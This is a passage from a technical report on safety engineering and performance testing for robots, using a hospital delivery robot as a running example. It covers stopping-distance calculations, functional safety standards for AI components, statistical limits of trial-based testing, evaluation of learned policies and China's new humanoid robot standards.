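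If the specification requires the robot to run for a year without a restart, somebody has to write a test for that. A tester can catch the counter error without waiting 50 days by setting the counter just below its limit and watching what happens a second later. The standard also calls for traceability, so that developers can follow each safety requirement forward to the code and tests, and back again. Traceability would show that someone had dropped the one-year requirement. It is much less useful for a requirement that nobody thought of, such as the weight check missing from the delivery robot's gripper.

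Evidence that a team followed every stage of a development process is weaker than a measured failure rate would be, because the team can follow every stage and still produce a bad program. But demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing alone would take an impractical number of hours, and the team would have to start the tests again after every change to the code.

### How a delay becomes a distance

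ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has a 2025 edition, its latest. It allows people and robots to share a space under certain conditions. One way to do this is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot continuously measures its distance from people and stops before anyone can reach it while it is moving. The same physics of stopping applies to a hospital delivery robot, although it isn't an industrial robot.

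Suppose a person and a robot are moving straight towards each other. The robot takes a time t₁ to detect the person and begin braking, and a further time t₂ to come to a halt. The person keeps walking throughout, while the robot travels at full speed during t₁ and then rolls a braking distance b. The separation they need at the start is

S = v_person × (t₁ + t₂) + v_robot × t₁ + b + m

where m is a margin for errors in measurement.

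Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot drives at 1.0 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the required separation is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

Now a software update adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time, though every answer the computer gives is still correct. Both of them keep moving during the delay, so the extra distance is (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.4, or 1.04 metres, and the total nearly doubles to 2.13 metres.

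If nobody changes the robot's settings, it will still react only when the person is 1.09 metres away. The two will meet 0.42 seconds later, but the brakes take 0.5 seconds to come on, so the robot will hit her at full speed. Engineers who know about the delay can increase the separation to 2.13 metres, but then the robot will stop for many more of the people it meets. Or they can keep the separation at 1.09 metres and slow the robot to about nine centimetres per second. Faster computing is therefore worth paying for, even if it makes no noticeable difference when few people are around.

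The formula's result is only as accurate as the speeds used in it. A child running at three metres per second would need another 0.56 metres, even with the original, faster software.

Developers need to know the robot's longest reaction time, because an average can badly mislead them. If the robot takes ten readings a second and one in 10,000 is delayed by 0.4 seconds, the average hardly changes, but the robot will react slowly 36 times in a ten-hour day. Most of these delays will happen when nobody is near. IEC 61508's software techniques include designs with a guaranteed maximum cycle time or response time, and a fixed allocation of computing resources. According to TR 5469, all of these are also applicable to AI components.

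Guarantees are harder to give when several programs share a computer. A crowded corridor gives the delivery robot's navigation software more objects to process, and if that software takes processor time from the stop function, the stop function will be slowest when the corridor is most crowded. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote has an annex on preventing such interference. It covers independence in memory, so that one program cannot overwrite another's data, and independence in time. Running the stop function on a separate computer is simpler but requires extra hardware.

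A program can also check the separation while the robot is working. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that did this in a robotics competition organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a simulated warehouse, software checked the distance between a person and a robot hanging from an overhead gantry, using limits derived from the standards for collaborative robots. The project shows that such a rule can be precise enough for a machine to check. It shows less about how well a real robot would measure the distance, since a simulator can supply everyone's exact position.

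### Errors that pass from one program to the next

A robot usually runs a chain of programs that interpret sensor readings, plan movements and control the motors. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planning software began to pull over when the car should have stayed still. The operator paid a settlement of several million dollars.

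A careful driver pulls over after most collisions, but doing so would have been wrong here even if the planner had executed it perfectly. A functional safety engineer who had specified "pull over after a collision" as the route to a safe state could have tested that function for months without finding a fault. Whether a state was safe depended on where the pedestrian was, and the car's estimate of that position was wrong. A good specification would have defined what the car should do when it is unsure what it has hit. On a city street it should obviously stay still, though perhaps not on a railway crossing.

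Yang and colleagues conclude that engineers should examine the whole chain as well as the separate parts. Other incidents they mention are harder to learn from. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot lost control during testing and damaged equipment, and the reports attributed this to a malfunction. An investigator could not tell from that word whether the cause was a loose cable, a sign error in the balance software or a bad policy, each of which would need a different remedy.

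Fault injection is one way to study how errors spread before anyone gets hurt. A tester could freeze the delivery robot's distance reading for 0.4 seconds and see whether the planner detects that the reading is out of date. The timing matters because if someone is within three metres of the robot for only two per cent of the day, about 98 out of 100 freezes at random moments will have no effect, and the robot will look far more robust than it is. Freezing the reading just as the dummy comes round the corner is a better test, but the tester then has to think of the dangerous moments in advance and will miss some.

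It can also be hard to say what the robot should have done. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, by Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), cites earlier research on systems with autonomous functions, which found that test procedures and expected results were easier to obtain for normal behaviour than for abnormal behaviour. Most testers can say what the robot should do when its sensor works, but if the sensor freezes while the robot is halfway into a lift, they first have to decide whether it is acceptable to stop in the doorway, which might trap a patient inside.

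Safety standards were slow to address autonomous systems. When Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues surveyed developers in the spring of 2019, established standards such as ISO 26262, for cars, were written for complex systems that might have some automation. Guidelines specifically for autonomous systems appeared several years later.

### Where the rules meet learned components

According to TR 5469 (2024), the established functional safety standards do not cover the use of AI, and some forbid it. IEC 61508's table of software architecture techniques includes the entry "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which the responsible committee is reviewing. That entry covers only fault correction, and a developer who wants a learned program to detect patients needs to know much more.

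TR 5469 sorts the cases first by what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column are for the hospital robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A learned detector decides when to brake |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | A learned check reports that a sensor lens is dirty |
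| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning program sets the braking thresholds in advance |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and no automatic decisions follow | A program suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A navigation policy cuts corners, so the brakes have to act more often |
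| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A chatbot on a separate computer greets visitors |

Level C is easy to overlook. The learned policy that cuts corners has no control over the emergency brake, so a manufacturer might leave the policy out of the safety analysis. But if the policy creates ten times as many emergencies, and the brake fails in the same small share of them, the robot will hit ten times as many people.

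The other axis is how well engineers can check the technology. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle. Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Class III covers AI for which no known methods could reduce the risk enough when the report came out. One component can contain several classes. The code libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, since they are ordinary software, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand would be Class I.

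For Class III technology, the scheme has no suitable set of requirements at any level from A1 to C. At level D, the existing standards apply whatever the class. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep learned software away from the safety function, and doing so is probably wise for most robots today. To reach level D, the manufacturer of the delivery robot would have to show not only a separate circuit board but also that the brakes can cope with the worst the policy could do, perhaps by letting the safety function limit the speed near corners.

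The scheme also restricts when a robot may learn. Its table allows learning in use only at level D and limits learning at levels A1 to C to the development stage. Elsewhere TR 5469 is slightly less strict, calling for very careful consideration before using a system at the higher levels if it changes its own behaviour. BS 8611 is more permissive about learning in use. Under the TR 5469 table, a navigation policy that affects the demands on the brakes could not learn on the ward, however well the hospital recorded its changes.

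### Why the software rules do not fit a trained network

An annex to TR 5469 examines whether each of IEC 61508's software techniques could apply to AI. Many can. For instance, coding standards work for the libraries, and some of the tools that run a finished network are certified. The trained network is more difficult because its behaviour depends on numbers set by training, not written by a programmer. A certified tool could run a network reliably and on time while the network failed to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

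It is hard to specify everything an autonomous robot must detect. The report gives the example of a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on the road, which would require developers to define every kind of pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair. In practice, training data replace the specification, so developers have no separate requirement about wheelchairs to trace to a line of code or a test. An older solution for some sensors is to break detection down into smaller functions. Standards for person-detecting devices may require, for example, that the device return a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels or measurements. Testers can check such a requirement whatever the underlying technology, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the device will recognise every person.

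Developers also cannot treat one risk at a time. In ordinary safety software, they try to design each protective measure so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and can then test each by itself. Suppose the hospital robot's detector misses wheelchairs, and the developers add 5,000 pictures of wheelchairs to its training data. Training adjusts the same numbers the detector uses to recognise children and people on crutches, so the new pictures may improve one kind of detection and worsen another. After each correction, developers must retest every other kind of detection. The regression testing in the third edition of IEC 61508 will help if the old test set included children and crutches.

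Redundant networks can also fail together, just as one bag of saline could disable both stopping circuits. The annex allows a second network as a check on the first, but recommends considering differences in the training data as well as in the software. Two networks with different designs could both miss a wheelchair if they were trained on the same images.

Conditions may also change after training. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes a model that uses distance measurements to judge how close a person may safely come to a machine. If the machine's speed later increases and the model doesn't take speed into account, its answers become wrong even though the sensor and the people behave as before. The separation formula would have given the new distance because speed is one of its terms.

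TR 5469 doesn't rule out learned software in safety functions, and one of its reasons for considering AI is that it may offer new ways of reducing risk. A conventional distance sensor can't tell a patient from a linen trolley, so a robot that relies on one can't give the patient more room. A learned detector could slow the robot early whenever it recognised a walking frame, while the conventional sensor could still stop the robot in every case. Anyone the detector missed would have no less protection than before. TR 5469 puts such additions at level C, as long as the acceptable level of risk doesn't depend on them. The danger is that the hospital gets used to the detector and raises the robot's speed because accidents are rare, which would make the acceptable level of risk depend on the detector.

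TR 5469 holds that the required level of safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI, so a manufacturer can't ask for a lower level on the grounds that a neural network is hard to check.

### The standards still to come

TR 5469 is a technical report that describes methods and problems, so manufacturers cannot comply with it as they can with IEC 61508. ISO and IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. The first part contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Developers are to use it with the existing functional safety standards. The third part will contain worked examples. That part was still a committee draft when its comment period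 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, also titled *Artificial intelligence*.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on its software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope published by BSI lists three classes of software technology, applies the software part to Class I, and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. Until the new edition comes out, developers have to use the 2010 edition.

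## Requirements on functional capacities and how they are tested

A hospital robot whose gripper can hold only 2.4 kilograms will drop a 3-kilogram box of saline, even if it has reliable brakes, sound memory and a fast computer. The manufacturer therefore has to state what the robot must be able to do, precisely enough that a tester could show if it falls short.

### Turning a capacity into a requirement

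A testable requirement specifies a task, a measure, a threshold and the conditions that apply. "Carries medicines to the wards" is too vague to test. For the delivery robot, the task might be to lift a box from a shelf onto its own tray. The measure is the share of attempts in which the box arrives undamaged within 30 seconds, and the threshold is 99 per cent. The conditions are that the box is dry, made of cardboard and no heavier than two kilograms. The nurse's saline falls outside these conditions, so the designer can see that the robot needs a way to weigh a box and refuse it if it is too heavy.

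A robot's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. The term comes from driverless cars, where a domain might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. For the delivery robot, it would cover floors, slopes, lighting, door widths and crowding.

These conditions also have to be measurable, which "a dry floor" is not. To brake from one metre per second in 0.3 seconds, the robot needs a friction coefficient of about 0.34 between its wheels and the floor. If mopping lowers the coefficient to 0.2, braking takes about half a second and 26 centimetres. The separation the robot needs from someone walking towards it then rises from 1.09 metres to 1.53. A better condition would be a coefficient of at least 0.35, which a technician can measure.

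Somebody then has to keep the robot inside its domain. If the robot can detect its wheels slipping, it can slow down by itself. If it can't, the cleaners have to follow a timetable that keeps them and the robot apart, which makes the hospital responsible for part of the safety case, perhaps without realising it. The manufacturer could also assume that every floor is wet and always use 1.53 metres, but the robot would then make more unnecessary stops.

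Five conditions with four settings each already give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of settings from different conditions at least once. These tests would reveal a failure that always happens on a wet floor in dim light, but could easily miss one that also requires a crowd.

### Standard tests for arms, wheels and rubble

ISO 9283 (1998) describes how to measure the performance of industrial robot arms. Its best-known test shows how closely an arm returns to the same place.

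The testers attach the rated load to the arm and let the arm warm up. They choose five points inside a cube in the space where the arm will work, one at the centre and four towards the corners of a diagonal plane. The arm moves to all five in turn, 30 times. Each time it stops and settles, an outside instrument such as a laser tracker records the hand's actual position.

For each point, the testers average the 30 recorded positions. The distance from that average to the commanded position is the accuracy. They then measure how far each recording lies from the average and calculate the repeatability,

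RP = l̄ + 3s

where l̄ is the mean of those 30 distances and s is their standard deviation.

Suppose the recorded positions lie an average of 0.04 millimetres from their mean position, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the mean position is 1.2 millimetres from the commanded one. The repeatability is then 0.10 millimetres, while the accuracy is twelve times worse. If a technician has moved the arm to a rack by hand and stored the position, only the repeatability matters for returning to it. If the robot works out the rack's position from a camera image, it will miss by about 1.2 millimetres every time and may break a sample tube. Calibration can remove most of a constant offset but not the scatter.

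ISO 18646 is a series of standards for service robots, with parts on wheeled movement, navigation and manipulation. The part on wheeled movement includes tests of stopping, driving on slopes and crossing sills. The sill test would show whether the delivery robot can get into a lift.

The American standards body ASTM International publishes tests for mobile robots in factories. It also publishes tests, developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for response robots that enter collapsed buildings. Real rubble varies, so the response tests replace it with ramps, stairs and fields of wooden posts of different heights, which any laboratory can build. A person often steers these robots remotely, so the result then partly reflects the operator's skill.

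These methods generally specify how to measure performance but leave the threshold to the buyer. That is sensible for an arm that may paint cars or pack biscuits, but it means a hospital can't tell from "tested to ISO 9283" whether the arm is good enough.

### When nothing is broken

A laser distance sensor measures how long light takes to return from a surface. When a delivery robot approaches a glass door, much of the light passes through and returns from the wall behind. The robot therefore drives into the door, even though its sensor, computer and program all work as specified.

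ISO 21448 (2022) deals with this kind of harm in road vehicles. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that isn't good enough for its situation, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to hospital robots, but their developers can borrow its method.

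Developers first describe the function and its domain. They then look for insufficiencies, such as a laser sensor that can't detect glass, and for the triggering conditions that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as a closed glass door on the route. If the risk is too high, they can improve the function by adding an ultrasonic sensor, which does detect glass, or narrow the domain by keeping the robot out of corridors with glass doors. The hospital could also stick an opaque strip across each door at the height of the laser. The developers then test again and keep monitoring the robot after release.

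The method divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers address known hazardous scenarios, such as the glass door, through design and testing. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address, and developers look for them with long trial runs, random simulations and reports from the field.

A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's gives a rough measure of how much remains to be found. The chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind is about

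(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

Suppose a trial on one ward logs 300 awkward encounters, and 12 kinds of encounter occur only once. About 4 per cent of future encounters will be of a kind that nobody has logged. This estimate applies only to the same ward and similar weeks, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

### What a run of successes proves

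A robot that passes ten tests out of ten might still fail often. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent, and for large n that rate is very nearly

p = 3/n

A robot that completes 100 deliveries without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. For ten trials without a failure, the approximation gives 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

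The range of plausible success rates is wider when a robot fails some of its trials. A manufacturer could advertise a 90 per cent success rate for a robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. A robot with a true rate of 68 per cent would succeed 18 or more times in only one in 40 such tests, and a robot with a true rate of 99 per cent would succeed 18 or fewer times about as rarely.

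A requirement should therefore specify the number of trials as well as the pass mark. If a buyer wants a success rate of at least 90 per cent and accepts any robot that succeeds in at least nine of ten trials, a robot with a true rate of only 80 per cent will pass 38 per cent of the time. The buyer could instead demand 29 successes in a row, which a robot with a true rate below 90 per cent will achieve less than 5 per cent of the time. But a good robot with a true rate of 95 per cent will pass that test only 23 per cent of the time. Running more trials and allowing a few failures is fairer to both buyer and supplier, but costs more.

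Independence between attempts is a strong condition. A tester learns much less from twenty attempts with the same box on the same shelf on one afternoon than from twenty attempts with different boxes on different days.

Failures that injure people must be so rare that testing alone is an impractical way to show that a robot meets the requirement. The delivery robot's stopping circuit was allowed at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours. To show this by testing alone, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take about 3,400 years with one robot running day and night, or more than three years with a thousand.

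Butler and Finelli made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined two methods that appear to reduce the testing needed. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they correct the program, but Butler and Finelli found that this also needs too much testing. Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of the program, so that if one fails, another may still work. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But the failures may not be independent, because different programmers may make mistakes on the same hard case. Showing by experiment that they are independent would take about as many hours of testing as the method was meant to save.

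*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to be driven to test their safety. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate for driverless cars was no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require data from nearly a hundred deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A bigger fleet would take less time but expose more people to cars not yet shown to be safe.

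Testers can do better by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose somebody is standing behind one corner in 20. If the delivery robot meets a dummy behind a corner 3,000 times without touching it, its collision rate in that situation is probably below one in 1,000, and its rate over all corners below one in 20,000. Showing the same thing in normal service would take 60,000 corners. At 200 corners a day, this limit still allows one collision every hundred days, which isn't safe enough. The limit also depends on estimates of how often people really stand behind corners and how much they behave like a dummy, which the tests can't check.

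### How researchers test a learned policy

For a learned policy, researchers often report only a success rate, sometimes without the number of attempts or a definition of success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, wave the cup about for a few seconds and tip it over on the table. Two called the attempt a failure and one a success. The team therefore recommends that the person who designs the behaviour write the success criteria in advance and that somebody else judge the attempts.

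Small changes in the room can affect a robot's performance more than the choice of policy. Researchers tested a shirt-folding policy from several matched starting positions, and on four of them it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After the laboratory was reorganised, they put the shirts back in the same four positions and the policy failed all eight times. If the success rate were still 65 per cent, eight failures in a row would happen by chance less than once in 4,000 such series. If the researchers had used new positions, they might have attributed the failures to the shirts instead of the changes in the room.

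Success rates can also hide the information users care about most, such as how a robot fails. In a test of putting an energy bar on a tray, one policy succeeded 13 times out of 20 and another 14 times, which is no real difference. But six of the first policy's seven failures came from a failed grasp or a dropped bar, while the second policy picked up the bar every time and failed six times by carrying it away from the tray or putting it somewhere else. In a hospital, the first policy could break blood samples, while the second could deliver them to the wrong place. The researchers also didn't count collisions with other objects as failures, which is reasonable in a study of grasping, but a buyer who saw only "70 per cent" would not know that collisions were excluded.

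Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest evaluating each attempt with a list of yes-or-no questions. In a pancake test, one policy flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task in only 4. Nearly all its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards, so its developers knew what to improve.

They also recommend rules that a computer can score. For a rule such as "always stay at least 80 centimetres from a person", the margin for each run is the smallest distance during the run minus 80 centimetres. A robot with margins of 60 centimetres in ten runs and a robot with margins of 2 centimetres in ten runs would both pass every run, but only the second is close to failing. With so few trials, the margins are probably more informative than the number of passes, as long as the robot or the laboratory can measure the distance accurately.

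*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) applied many of these practices on a larger scale. Most of the people who wrote the 2024 recommendations also worked at the institute, so the study isn't independent support for those recommendations. A large behavior model is a policy that learns many tasks from demonstrations, in this case about 1,700 hours of them. The team gave such models extra training on a particular task, then compared them with policies that had learned only that task.

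The researchers ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. They set up each starting position using a picture laid over the live camera image, then ran every policy from it in random order before moving to the next. The judges didn't know which policy was running. Other people checked about 27 per cent of a larger set of nearly 2,700 runs, and disagreed with the original judges about success in 2.3 per cent of them.

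The large models did better overall than the single-task policies, and their advantage was clearer under distribution shift, when the situations a robot meets differ from those it learned from. In simulation, the large model clearly beat the single-task policy on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under shift, although shift lowered success on most tasks.

The absolute success rates are much less useful, because a buyer can't use them to predict how often a robot will succeed at work. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50 per cent success, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. Even after 50 trials, a policy that succeeded 25 times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. Newer policies probably also have different rates.

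Some failures were odd. When the simulated task was to turn a cup upside down, the large model's robot didn't move at all in 89 of 200 runs, but the problem disappeared when the conditions changed. The researchers also discovered only after the evaluation that they had made an error in preparing the training data, which they reported.

### Robots that fall over when the power fails

For the delivery robot, standing still is a safe state. A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its tip hits the ground at about seven metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A humanoid's knees would probably fold and reduce this speed, but the fall could still injure someone underneath.

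ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for this problem. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee avoided defining the term by covering industrial mobile robots that are "dynamically stable", meaning that they can fall over without power, which includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish the standard around May 2028. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part.

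The developer of a walking robot has to decide what it should do in place of an immediate stop. One option is to kneel before switching off. If kneeling takes two seconds, the robot needs enough stored energy to keep its joints, sensors and balance software working for two seconds after the main supply fails. The ability to kneel, a functional capacity, then becomes part of a safety function. A tester could check it by cutting the power at a hundred different moments in the robot's stride, including while it is on a slope or carrying a box. Even if the robot never falls in these tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

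*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that researchers have been slow to adopt the main safety standards. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

### China's thresholds

China has moved faster than ISO and has taken up a different question, how capable a humanoid should be. Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics* describes a plan for the whole field, released in February 2026 by a committee under the industry ministry. The plan has six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, whole systems, applications, and safety and ethics.

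The market regulator then approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They cover general rules, perception, planning, movement, manipulation and a simulation platform for testing. The perception standard, at least, is only recommended, so a manufacturer can choose not to follow it.

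Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, gives some of the figures.

| Capacity | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Stable walking on flat ground without a load | At least 1 metre per second |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 metres per second (advised) |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90 per cent success |
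| Grasping fragile or easily deformed objects | At least 85 per cent success |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | 15 kilograms or more (advised) |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95 per cent accuracy |
| Updating the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 times a second |
| Calculating whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |

The walking requirement is complete and includes its conditions. A 90 per cent grasp rate depends heavily on the choice of objects and the number of attempts, as the earlier calculations show. E Lei says that the figures are minimums and that the drafters arrived at them in discussions with established manufacturers, start-ups and users.

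A minimum success rate of 90 per cent is too low for some jobs. A robot that makes a hundred grasps a day at this rate will fail ten times a day on average. That may not matter much in a parcel warehouse, where the robot can try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 99 per cent of the time, but they rarely are, since a parcel that is slippery on the first attempt is usually slippery on the second. A robot that drops a glass vial can't try again, so the 85 per cent minimum for fragile objects would be too low for a hospital pharmacy.

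Meeting the threshold for each separate ability also doesn't guarantee that a robot can do a whole job reliably. Beijing Daily gives the example of a robot that takes a cup of water from a table and hands it to someone sitting two metres away. If the robot understands the scene correctly 95 per cent of the time and grasps the cup 90 per cent of the time, and these are independent, it does both only 85.5 per cent of the time. It could also fail by spilling the water as it walks over.

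The main benefit is that buyers can compare manufacturers' claims, which they couldn't do when manufacturers counted "items sorted per hour" in different ways. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry's draft guideline, open for comment until 23 September, aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading humanoids' capabilities. Gasgoo reports that a separate document classifying the intelligence of robots has reached the approval stage.

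Grades would help buyers who can't read a test report, but their usefulness depends largely on how the graders combine the scores. If they average them, a robot that walks very well but often drops things could get the same grade as one that is decent at both walking and gripping. If they use the lowest score, a robot bolted to a workbench would get a poor grade because it can't climb stairs. A separate grade for each kind of job would avoid both problems but require many grades.

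### Does a test score carry over to real work?

Manufacturers like to show humanoids dancing, but Zhu, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *人形机器人最缺一把“尺子” 全国首个团体标准在杭出台* that a robot that dances in a laboratory may not work steadily on a production line. According to Xinhua, this is partly because reflections and dust disturb a robot's perception, and continuous work heats its motors and wears out its parts. A twenty-minute test would reveal almost none of these problems.

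The shirt-folding policy shows that the objection also applies to careful tests. The policy lost all its measured ability when the laboratory was reorganised, and a hospital differs from the original laboratory much more than the reorganised one did.

One robot's test score may not apply to another of the same model. Gao Jiyang, who founded the robot company Galaxea, says in ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026) that large models can amplify subtle mechanical differences between units, so manufacturers have to calibrate each one. Testers can allow for this variation without running more trials by dividing the trials among several robots. If the average success rate is 90 per cent and individual robots vary around it with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a hundred trials on one robot estimate the average with a standard error of 5.8 points. Twenty trials on each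 of five robots reduce the error to 3.7 points.

One way to improve tests is to make them more like the robot's actual work. Zhu and colleagues report that a consortium set up by Hangzhou's market regulator has compiled and checked 76 test methods for humanoid robots that were missing from existing standards. Longer tests, and tests with dirty lenses or half-charged batteries, would all help. But a test that closely imitates one factory may be a poor guide to performance in another.

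Testers can also use simulation, which lets them vary the light, the floor and the objects thousands of times. The platform in China's new standards is supposed to make results credible and reproducible, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). But reproducible results can still differ from what happens in the real world. When the Toyota team ran the same tasks in simulation and on real robots, they expected simulation to be easier, but two tasks went better on the real robots. One was turning a mug the right way up, where the simulator's time limit had probably cut off attempts that would have succeeded. The other was putting a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table, and the team couldn't explain that result.

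It therefore makes sense to require tests both in simulation and in reality, and to compare the results. According to *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (Guo, 2026), the Chinese industry standard YD/T 6770, which came into force on 1 June 2026, sets out how to arrange the surroundings, choose the tasks, run the trials and calculate the scores for both. If five robots rank in the same order in both, a buyer has some reason to trust the simulator's results for a sixth. If the rankings differ, the simulator needs correcting before anyone uses its scores.

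Developers who know a fixed test's scenes in advance can also train a policy to score well on them without improving it elsewhere, and better simulation makes this easier. Test designers can instead publish the rules for generating scenes but keep the scenes themselves secret until the day of the test, or draw new ones at random for each test. Results become slightly less comparable, because one robot may get easier scenes, but these differences even out with enough scenes.

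Laboratory tests do not replace a trial at the place where the robot will work. A hospital could have a member of staff walk beside the robot on its deliveries for a month and count how often she has to step in. If she steps in twice in 3,000 deliveries, the hospital knows how often the robot needed help under its own working conditions, which it could not have learned from a laboratory score. It still has to decide whether that is rare enough for the robot to work unaccompanied.

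## The kinds of error that learning produces

A robot that learns can make errors while trying something new, and it can also learn to do something wrong and keep doing it. Suppose a delivery robot drops a box, and the staff member walking beside it has to catch the box. If the robot was testing a new grip, the error may never happen again, and the robot may even learn from it. If the robot learned that grip months ago and uses it for every box, it will drop another one tomorrow. Developers can't avoid the errors a robot makes while it learns, so they have to limit the harm they do. Errors the robot has already learned are harder to deal with, because it repeats them even though nothing in it has malfunctioned.

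### Errors that a robot needs

Trial and error works only if the robot sometimes does things that may turn out badly. Suppose a robot has used one grip 100 times and dropped ten boxes, and has used a new grip once and dropped the box. If it always chose the grip with the better record, it would never try the new one again, even if the new grip would hold 99 boxes out of 100. To find out how good the new grip is, the robot has to explore, which means choosing an action that doesn't look best. If the new grip holds only half the boxes, the robot will drop about 25 in 50 trials, 20 more than it would with the old grip.

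Failures can also be valuable as training data. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes four generations of a policy for an endoscopic robot. The first generation completed an insertion in 2 of 21 attempts. The developers trained the second on those two successes and also changed the robot's instructions and settings, and it succeeded 8 times. From then on they used the failed attempts too, and the next two generations succeeded 14 and 17 times. A separate line of policies that learned only from its own successes never succeeded more than 3 times in 21 attempts. The instructions kept changing between generations, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the failed attempts, but two successes alone give a policy little to learn from.

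The method in *Learning from Failure* (2026) works out a better action for the moments that led to a failure and adds the corrected version to the training data. *π*0.6* (2025) describes robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. They learned from demonstrations, their own attempts and times when a person took over. As the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, the training program scores each action by how much better things went than expected. This training roughly halved the failures, and on some of the harder tasks the robots got more than twice as much done in the same time.

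A halved failure rate is an improvement, but a buyer needs to know whether it fell from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 to 1. Newer claims need the same care. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) reports nearly perfect success on similar tasks, in its developers' own comparison. *ENPIRE* (2026), in which AI coding programs train two-armed robots, defines success as completing a task within eight retries. A robot that succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts would complete 94 per cent of tasks within eight attempts, if the attempts were independent.

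A robot that learns by exploring can do damage when an attempt fails. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a small robot that plays old video games by moving a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. The robot chose an action 15 times a second, and one choice in 64 was random, or about one every four seconds. In a video game this loses a few points. A delivery robot with the same settings would make about five random choices along a 20-metre corridor, even with people standing there.

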